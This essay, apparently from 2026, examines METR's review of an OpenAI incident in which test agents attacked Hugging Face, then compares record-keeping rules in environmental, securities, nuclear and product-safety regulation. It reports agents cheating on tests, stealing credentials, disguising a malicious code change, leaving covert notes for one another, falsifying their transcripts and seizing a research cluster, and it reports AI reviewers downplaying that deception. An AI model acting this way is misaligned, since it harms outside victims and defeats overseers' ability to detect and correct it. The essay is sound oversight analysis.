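Three people could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If the average was two million, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one transcript and 65 working years to read them all.

METR therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. OpenAI removed filters that had interfered with this work and raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR checked what it could by hand but had to trust the agents on much of the rest.

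The AI readers were not very reliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second AI reader review the case, the second reader suggested the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

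Such a bias most weakens METR's own findings that a behaviour was absent or rare. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack, and found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that tried. It also found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated security checks. Both findings may well be right, but a reader that sympathises with the agents is likely to overlook some of their deception, and METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. METR says its scans may have missed a few much clearer examples.

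Critics asked whether METR could have used a model from a different developer. OpenAI would probably have refused to send unredacted transcripts to a competitor's servers, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own machines. It might have been worse at analyzing the transcripts, but it would have been less likely to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR answers the broader complaint by saying that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. That seems right, so future investigators will face the same problem.

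### What Hugging Face's records corroborated

Hugging Face had evidence of the attack that OpenAI did not control. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own models. A detailed timeline followed on 27 July, two days before METR began work.

Hugging Face's timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between roughly 9 and 13 July. According to Elastic, a security software company, it identifies two ways in, one that exposed files on Hugging Face's servers and a later one that let the agents run commands there. OpenAI describes the same two, in the same order. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily action counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July. Message board activity in METR's data also peaks that day. Hugging Face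 says it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and METR's transcripts show agents losing access that day.

The two companies' findings also overlap. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the companies' exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

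With this much agreement, OpenAI is very unlikely to have made up or misdated the main steps of the attack. The agreement is weaker as a check on METR, which used both companies' timelines for some technical details. However, METR estimated its own times for the agents' actions, because OpenAI said that adding times to the transcripts would take too long. It based the estimates on moments when an agent happened to see the time, and tested the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR estimated that the first command ran on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI's figure is 16:07.

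METR says the agent that found the credentials on 10 July had two that worked, while OpenAI says it had 14. Hugging Face could probably settle this small disagreement, since it should know how many it had to revoke.

A more important disagreement is about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to steal. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they already knew how to produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, is closer to METR's view. It says worries about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. The only evidence about motives is in OpenAI's transcripts, so other records can't settle the disagreement, and METR's reading of the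 transcripts is valuable even though it is uncertain.

### What the agreed scope left out

Critics argued that the investigation, which OpenAI described as independent, was too small, too short and too much under OpenAI's control to count as such.

The complaint about time is fair, but OpenAI partly addressed it by inviting METR back twice. The original plan was for two days on site, and METR received most of the transcripts on the last visit. METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

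OpenAI commented on several drafts, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't tell how much the tone changed.

The limits on scope seem to have hindered outsiders more than either of these. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server and so erased an earlier message board. Agents had been leaving one another notes on Artifactory since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which its responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging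 Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. Both statements can be true if the 27 June finding never reached those leaders. Checking this would require interviews with the people on call and records of what they passed on, but METR had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident.

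The end date had a similar effect. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. METR found that about 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is correct for the attack on Hugging Face, as far as anyone can tell. But OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a third model, from the same family as Astra, used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Someone who read only METR's answer would not know that a third model was involved.

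OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour. It says that CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, helped validate its key findings. METR could not confirm those findings. It also could not confirm OpenAI's claim that the monitoring it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about how the monitor would do on a different case, because OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour.

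### The investigation METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

| METR's proposal | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
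| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for agents on the main board from 7 to 13 July; one from before 6 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, on the agents' behaviour and the data |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see what caused the behaviour (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the scope |
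| Assess whether the developer's fixes would work | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the narrower description, and METR published within six weeks of Hugging Face's first disclosure. OpenAI itself searched its training records for the causes, and it reports that cheating and serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. Nobody outside the company has publicly reproduced that analysis.

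The largest gap was probably the lack of access to the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out re-running parts of the attack, as Anthropic did with its own incidents in September. METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face relies largely on the agents' chains of thought and messages, and without the model METR could not test whether the reasons they gave had driven the attack.

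## Who bears the doubt when records are missing

OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack have at least two gaps. OpenAI erased the message board in early July, and resets wiped records of other activity. Both losses look like side effects of running the tests, but outsiders still have to decide whether to assume that nothing bad happened in the gaps, assume that something did, or draw no conclusion.

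Zhao treats the email whose approval record may have disappeared in the storage migration as undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure. This is fair to a firm that lost its logs by accident, but it can reward a firm that destroyed them deliberately. A firm that finds a violation in its logs will get a verdict of "contradicted" if it keeps them and "undecidable" if it loses them, so it gains by losing them unless the loss itself is penalized. Zhao leaves readers to discuss who should bear this uncertainty, but regulators in other fields have had to decide.

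### Air monitors that stop on bad days

American air quality rules give the benefit of the doubt to the record keeper when data are missing. States run the outdoor monitors that show whether their own counties meet federal limits, and a county that fails faces expensive controls on its factories. The rules typically allow a monitor to miss up to 25% of its required samples each quarter. Federal regulators ignore the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was no worse on them.

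In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked that assumption for 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Local governments issue public alerts when they forecast bad air, so the economists could see whether monitors stopped more often on alert days. One monitor in Jersey City normally captured 88% of its data, but on alert days the figure fell by 28 percentage points. Clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas had similar patterns. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues doubt this, but even if the cause were innocent, the missing data would make the air look cleaner than it was.

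A missing reading is evidence about the air only if readings go missing at different rates on alert days and ordinary days. The Jersey City monitor lost roughly 12% of its data on ordinary days and 40% on alert days, so a missing reading multiplies the odds that the day was an alert day by about 3.3. An auditor could likewise compare how often AI logs are missing from test runs with internet access and from runs without it.

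People may also change what they do when they can predict gaps in the records. Some air monitors run only one day in six, on a known schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Staff who know that an AI company doesn't log certain tests could likewise use those tests for their riskiest experiments.

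### Substitute values at power plants

The EPA treats gaps very differently for power plants. Most fossil-fuel plants must measure the gases in their chimneys continuously and report a figure for every hour of operation. If the monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with a substitute value, calculated by a formula that becomes less favourable to the plant as the monitor's record gets worse. The rules date from 1993 and were written for the Acid Rain Program, which requires a plant to hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) notes that other emissions trading programmes have since adopted them.

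The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and the monitor's availability. Availability is the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a year of continuous running) for which it has valid data, according to *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* in the eCFR, the online text of American federal regulations. Availability falls below 95% when the plant lacks valid data for more than 438 of those hours, and below 80% when it lacks valid data for more than 1,752.

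Suppose a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor fails for 30 hours. The readings just before and after the gap average 210 parts per million (ppm). Over the previous 720 hours with valid readings, the 90th percentile was 300 ppm, the 95th was 340 and the highest reading was 450. The plant's maximum potential concentration, the most it could emit under the worst conditions, is 2,000 ppm. At this plant, 100 ppm corresponds to half a ton of sulphur dioxide per hour. The table applies the formulas in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*.

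| Monitor availability | Substitute for a 30-hour gap | Value in this example | Tons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | The 90th percentile, or the average of the hours before and after if that is higher | 300 ppm | 45 |
| 90% to below 95% | The 95th percentile, or the same average if that is higher | 340 ppm | 51 |
| 80% to below 90% | The highest recent reading | 450 ppm | 67.5 |
| Below 80% | The maximum potential concentration | 2,000 ppm | 300 |

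If emissions actually stayed at 210 ppm, the plant emitted 31.5 tons. With the worst availability, it would have to report 300 tons and use 268.5 more allowances than it needed. Those extra allowances would have cost about $231,000 at the price of $860.07 each in EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction*, but only about $11 at the four cents each in EPA's *2023 SO2 Allowance Auction*. The same formula therefore deters carelessness only while allowances are expensive.

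A plant that can show its pollution controls were working during the gap may use a lower value, based on readings taken with the controls on. The EPA once proposed requiring plants to prove this with a measured correlation between the operating data and the amount of pollution removed. Companies objected to the cost, and the agency settled for a simpler check, according to EPA's *Revisions to the Definitions and the Continuous Emission Monitoring Provisions* (2002).

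EPA (2021) found that plants used substitute data for only 0.6% of operating hours from 2015 to 2019, and it says the rules give them an incentive to avoid gaps. The EPA had no comparable plants without the rules, so the figure doesn't show how much of this the rules caused. The formulas can also understate emissions during short gaps. A plant with good availability that loses six hours of data reports the average of the hours on either side. If its pollution controls failed during exactly those six hours and emissions rose to 1,500 ppm, it would report 6.3 tons instead of the 45 it emitted.

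### Brokers' records

American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, can be penalized for failing to keep a record even if nobody knows what it contained. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must make, and Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) sets out how to keep them. Firms must keep most of their business messages for three years and their main ledgers for six. In December 2021, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage $125 million for failing to keep staff's work messages on WhatsApp and other personal channels. The SEC did not have to prove that the messages concealed wrongdoing.

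Rule 17a-4 used to require firms to store any electronic records in a form nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers have had to follow the 2022 amendments to the rule since May 2023, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*. The amendments also let a firm use a system that allows changes if it keeps an audit trail from which someone can recreate an original that was altered, overwritten or erased, as SteelEye's *SEC adopts amendments to “future proof” electronic record keeping* explains.

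The rule also covers cases where a firm can't or won't produce its records. A designated third party must undertake to give regulators access, though since 2022 a designated executive of the firm can do so instead, according to InnReg's *SEC Rule 17a-4*. The third party is the stronger safeguard, since an executive may be involved in any wrongdoing. A cloud company that stores a broker's records can sign a version of the undertaking that the SEC adapted to how such companies hold data.

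The audit trail covers only the records a firm must keep. For example, a firm needs one for its daily list of purchases and sales but not for each update during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Nor can storage restore a trade that nobody entered. Investigators can usually find such a trade elsewhere, because the other side of the deal, the exchange and the clearing house also have records of it. But when an AI test runs entirely on the developer's machines, there may be no counterparty with a record of it.

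### Why Iraq's nuclear accounts balanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge whether a country is hiding nuclear material, but for two decades in Iraq it mostly checked the material the country declared. After Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972, inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, counted the fuel and compared the result with Iraq's accounts. Up to 1990 they reported nothing missing.

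After the Gulf War in 1991, a United Nations resolution gave inspectors much wider access. They found that Iraq had been building a large programme to enrich uranium for a weapon, with facilities at Tarmiya and in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not entered. The accounts had balanced because the secret programme did not depend on taking the declared fuel. More frequent or more careful counting at the declared reactors would not have revealed it. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but it had not done so in Iraq and would have needed some idea of where to look.

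The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements. It requires them to declare much more, including uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting. They may also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can measure the enrichment of single microscopic particles.

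Uranium particles left at a site are an independent record that is hard to erase. In 2003, inspectors sampled the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran after Iran had renovated it, and still found enriched uranium. Iran said the particles came from imported equipment, and later analysis supported this for most of the highly enriched uranium. The samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had never used nuclear material there, but they could not alone establish where all of the uranium had come from.

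The IAEA now gives two verdicts. For a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, it says at most that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a country with both agreements, it can say this of all nuclear material if it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. This second verdict is called the broader conclusion, and in recent years the IAEA has reached it for a little over 70 of the more than 130 countries with both agreements. Nobody can cite the IAEA as having cleared a country without the broader conclusion, though its absence isn't a finding of guilt. Countries also benefit from the broader conclusion because the agency can then reduce routine inspections.

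The same distinction would have helped readers of Anthropic's July 2026 report. A verdict limited to the transcripts Anthropic had identified would have left open the possibility of others, which turned out to exist.

### Checkpoints and gateways

AI developers can use several tools to make gaps in their logs harder to create or easier to notice. One is a hash chain, but it is weak on its own because whoever controls the log can cut off its end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome designs, explains that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like a complete but shorter one. To detect the cut, a verifier needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from a source outside the log. The administrator who could rewrite *BioFirewall*'s log also controls its verifier. The software can send fingerprints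 to an outside store, but its makers don't run one.

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's fingerprint held by another party. *Agent Flight Recorder* posts its checkpoints to a public blockchain, so no single company can withdraw them. Checkpoints can't reveal an event that the company never logged, but they limit how long it has to remove an entry undetected. If a developer deposits a checkpoint every hour, it has at most an hour, which usually ends long before anyone asks about the entry. Without checkpoints, it could still remove the entry undetected after receiving a subpoena.

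To find missing events, a second system has to keep its own log. Zhao suggests that standards require one for every class of consequential action. It could be a gateway or an authorization server, as in the March example, and someone should routinely compare its log with the agent's, checking each for entries missing from the other. The second log needs only the fields that settle the claim. For the March emails, those would be the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint, the time and the identity of the sending program, so the gateway would not have to keep the text.

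Zhao also recommends that the gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers an email. The gateway would then block unapproved emails, so auditors would not have to wonder later whether a missing approval had once existed. The check causes delays for the firm, and legitimate work stops if the authorization server breaks down.

### The Hearsay experiment

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, in which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second writer helps. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that lets a language model edit software, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. All 28 logs passed verification, because the entries were already false when the program computed their hashes.

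A separate process outside aider kept a ledger of every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. One check looked for ledger entries that were missing from aider's log, and found all 14 omissions. The reverse check found all 14 invented sentences. With all 28 cases detected, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is about 90%, if future cases resemble these.

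Dai and colleagues then tried more difficult versions. They ran five such programs, known as harnesses, on 14 short coding tasks and made one careful change to each log that had something suitable to alter. They applied the checks to each log without the original for comparison.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five log formats, some exceptions added after reading the logs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 without the later exceptions) |
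| Three harnesses with another company's model, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row shows why fixing the rules in advance matters. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the ledger, and each case needs an exception. When the checks allowed only the exceptions named beforehand, they wrongly flagged about a third of the clean logs. The second row is better evidence because Dai and colleagues committed to every rule before the first run.

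With the ledger, Dai and colleagues also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model tries to use several tools at once, then asks for a single action. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from 19 of its 28 runs in the second test, though the saved logs looked complete. Nothing suggests that the developers meant to conceal anything. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

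Reading the logs more carefully was a poor substitute for having the ledger. One AI reader, given the 115 logs from the first set of runs, identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. METR relied heavily on AI readers in its work at OpenAI, and these results suggest that such readers would miss many carefully made changes.

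Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text, but the original check passed all 35 entries that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log. A stricter version of the check fixed this, though it flagged two of 21 clean logs from one harness.

In another experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, and wrote the same false result in its log. The false result also appeared in the ledger of messages. The record of programs revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because that record included each test's exit code. An exit code shows only whether the test passed, so a change to the details of a final result could still go unnoticed.

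The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and ran under a single operator, so the experiment shows little about agents that work for days. Its main assumption is that the operator running the ledger is honest. Dai and colleagues partly tested this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 messages from the runs with fixed rules. All of them matched the ledger exactly. A business that uses another company's model could make the same check. But when OpenAI or Anthropic tests its own model, one company may run the harness, the ledger and the model. The company then still holds any log kept outside the harness, so an outsider needs a record from someone else, such as a cloud host.

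A ledger like this might have helped METR at OpenAI. Some agents there changed their transcripts to show commands that had not run, and a list of the programs that started should have exposed the mismatch. The ledger would have needed to be on machines the agents couldn't reach, since they later gained full control of a research cluster.

### What AI could borrow

The brokers' approach would be the easiest to adopt. A law could list the records a developer must keep from its internal tests, set how long to keep them, and penalise losing them, whatever they contained. The list should include unfinished transcripts, because otherwise resets could erase activity, just as brokers' updates during the day disappear. An outside custodian could promise to open the records if the company refused. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the ledger had to be about 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked,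 and their inefficient way of storing it took up 2.78 times the size of the logs. Companies could probably afford that much storage for tests, but customers' chats are more difficult because companies have promised to delete many of them.

A modest automatic penalty for every loss of records seems fair, with heavier ones for deliberate deletion. This may seem harsh on a developer whose server failed, but the developer decides where its agents run and what they can reach, so it is in the best position to prevent the loss. Courts reserve their most severe sanctions for companies that meant to destroy evidence, as the dispute over OpenAI's chat logs showed. That test suits AI poorly, because an agent may delete its own log without anyone at the company wanting it to.

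Substitute values are harder to apply to AI logs. A gap in a power plant's records is easy to spot because the number of hours in a day is fixed and the electricity it sold shows when it was running. A missing AI run leaves no visible gap in a folder of transcripts, so the developer would first need a trustworthy count of its runs, perhaps from the cloud host's bills or the system that assigns jobs to machines.

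With such a count, a regulator could require developers to include the missing runs in their statistics. The earlier example had ten million runs and a clean sample consistent with up to 1,000 incidents. Suppose 1% of the runs, or 100,000, left no transcript. If the lost runs were like the others, the limit would stay at 1,000. Counting every lost run as an incident would raise the limit to almost 101,000, which would make the search nearly useless. A rule could instead assume that incidents were more common in the lost runs by a fixed multiple. The limit would be 1,090 if they were ten times as common and 1,990 if they were 100 times as common. With 5% of runs missing and the higher multiple, it would be 5,950.

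These multipliers are arbitrary. The EPA takes most of its substitutes from a plant's own recent readings, but a developer with no known incidents has no such history. A regulator could base the multiplier on how much more often logs go missing in risky runs than in ordinary ones. It would also have to decide what a developer must do when the number is higher, because there are no allowances to buy. It could, for example, require more testing or stronger safeguards. Even then, a company that knew a missing transcript showed a catastrophe would gladly accept the substitute. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a regulator could score lost attempts as successes, though METR's trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows how much such a choice can change a result.

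The nuclear approach suits the broadest claims, such as "none of our models has ever broken into an outside system". An evaluator could confirm a narrower statement about the logs it received and withhold the broader one until it had a count of all runs, access to places the developer had not listed, and some outside records. Network traffic and victims' server logs are the nearest equivalent to uranium particles, but providers routinely delete such logs and many victims never check them. Verification that requires wide access is also slow. Japan's Additional Protocol took effect in December 1999, and the IAEA did not reach the broader conclusion until 2004. AI developers replace their models within months, so an evaluator would have to certify the company's record-keeping more than any particular model.

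All of this depends on someone keeping the second record honestly. China moved the operation of air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms that the central government chose. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them. According to slides on the same study, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% after such purchases, while satellite measurements showed no change. A cloud host that earns billions from an AI developer might face similar pressure. The Chinese case came to light because the satellites provided a further record that neither the local governments nor their monitors controlled.

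## How often raw records overturn the company's account

Second ledgers, outside custodians and people to read the logs all cost money, and most of it would be wasted if companies' own summaries were usually accurate. People who argue about this tend to reason from famous cases such as Cruise, whose full video showed what its crash reports had left out. Companies can reply that newspapers rarely cover summaries that turn out to be correct. Four other disputes show what can happen to a company's account when outsiders read the underlying records, but not how often it happens. Researchers have a rough answer for medicine because they reanalysed clinical trials without selecting for scandals.

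### The patients' forms in Study 329

In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues published a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in 275 adolescents with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older drug, imipramine, over eight weeks. The paper concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated. It gave readers only totals. The trial's sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), held the case report forms, on which doctors recorded what happened to each patient.

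New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials of the drug in children, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts. GSK settled and agreed to publish reports of its trials. Years later, it let a team of independent researchers read the original forms through a remote viewing system. One of them, Jon Jureidini, told IFLScience that the arrangement made the work much harder than he had expected. The team spent about 1,000 hours on the forms of 93 patients, 34% of the total.

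The 2001 paper reported suicidal thoughts or gestures in five patients on paroxetine, under the heading "emotional lability", and in one on placebo. The reanalysis found suicidal or self-harming behaviour in 11 patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. It also counted 481 adverse events of all kinds on paroxetine, compared with 265 in the paper and 338 in the company's own longer report. The paper's count was lower partly because it left out the rarer kinds.

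Much of the difference in the suicidal cases came from coding. Someone has to translate each doctor's notes into standard terms before adverse events can be counted, and a term such as "mood lability" makes a suicidal episode sound mild. A researcher with only the coded table could have checked the company's arithmetic and found nothing wrong.

The reanalysis also contradicted the claim that paroxetine worked. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury and colleagues (2015) reported that scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily explain. They concluded that readers should not treat published conclusions about efficacy and safety as authoritative.

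Keller and colleagues rejected the charge of misreporting as "pejorative and wrong". They said it was unsurprising that 15 years of improved methods allowed a better analysis of adverse events, according to Psychiatric News (2015). That is fair about the coding but doesn't explain the claim of efficacy, since the reanalysis found no advantage on any outcome the trial had specified in advance. The reanalysis had weaknesses too. Jureidini had done paid work for a law firm in a class action over the study. The team also selected the 93 patients non-randomly, choosing those who had dropped out of the trial and eight others whom the company's report showed to be suicidal. This was a sensible way to recheck known cases, but it could have missed events among the other 182 patients.

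The forms changed the scientific record more than they changed medical practice. British regulators had advised against paroxetine for under-18s in 2003, and American regulators had added a warning about suicidal behaviour in 2004, more than a decade before the reanalysis. Both relied on trial data that companies had to give them, which supports the case for letting public authorities demand records. The journal did not put an expression of concern on the 2001 paper until October 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes a senior editor at the *BMJ*, which had published the reanalysis, calling the notice "devoid of detail". A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*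 (2026).

### Two readings of Toyota's throttle software

Raw records do not always settle a dispute. In the late 2000s, many Toyota drivers complained that their cars had sped up on their own. Toyota blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, and denied that its electronic throttle was at fault. Drivers could not check because the throttle software was a trade secret.

In 2010, the NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes "unrestricted access" to the throttle's designs and source code. The engineers used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code for a path that could open the throttle by itself, and found none. They also tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. Strong electromagnetic interference sometimes made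 the engines slow down or stall, but never made the cars accelerate.

The engineers identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. One was a malfunction of the main processor that its monitoring system didn't detect. The other required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. NASA found the first of those sensor faults in a real pedal, where a tin whisker, a tiny crystal that can grow from tin plating, had caused a partial short circuit. If such shorts were common, they should have left fault codes in Toyota's warranty data, but NASA didn't find the expected pattern.

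NASA wrote that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur", though it did not think the electronics were a likely cause. It had good reason to be cautious, because drivers reported such events only about once per 100,000 vehicles a year, and NASA had no record of what the cars did just before they crashed. The crash recorder in the 2005 Camry, the model it studied most closely, stored no data from before a crash.

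IEEE Spectrum's *NASA can't find unintended acceleration causes in Toyota's electronic throttle control system* quotes Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, as saying "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" and adding "Period". The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer who said only that NASA had found "no evidence" of such a malfunction, and NASA's report warned against concluding from this that none existed. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the investigation, complained that the NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

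Lawyers for injured drivers eventually obtained the source code through discovery. They hired Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, whose team studied it in a guarded room for more than 18 months. In October 2013, Barr testified in an Oklahoma trial over the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, which injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. He said a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle while the engine kept running, and that the car's fail-safes would not reliably catch this. He also said NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory had hardware protection against such errors.

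The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, then began settling hundreds of similar claims. But Barr had shown only that such a failure was possible, not that it had happened in Bookout's car, and he said it might leave no trace. Toyota continued to blame the driver. NASA had not ruled out an undetected software fault, so the disagreement was largely about how likely one was. Neither side could settle that from the code without a log from a car that had accelerated unintentionally.

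Prosecutors did overturn another part of Toyota's account. In 2014, the company paid $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled customers about the floor mats and sticking pedals. It had acknowledged both causes all along but had concealed how far the problems extended.

### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

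Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Starting in May 2023, they asked the company for the "snapshot", a package of data that a Tesla car compiles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected. Tesla told them it had never received the complete package.

The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) says Tesla explained that it normally indexes each snapshot by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks it and files the contents under a trip number. Tesla said it searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the snapshot. In May 2024, it told the court that it had already handed over all the log data it had.

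But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them that August. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that he opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the key data within minutes. The car had marked its copy for deletion but had not yet erased it. The memory also showed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

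Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said a "ridiculous perfect storm" had kept it from finding the data. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden evidence that helped its case. The plaintiffs thought the concealment was deliberate, and could cite testimony from a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team that someone had probably acted to delete the copy in the central database. Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. In April 2025, she found the company negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

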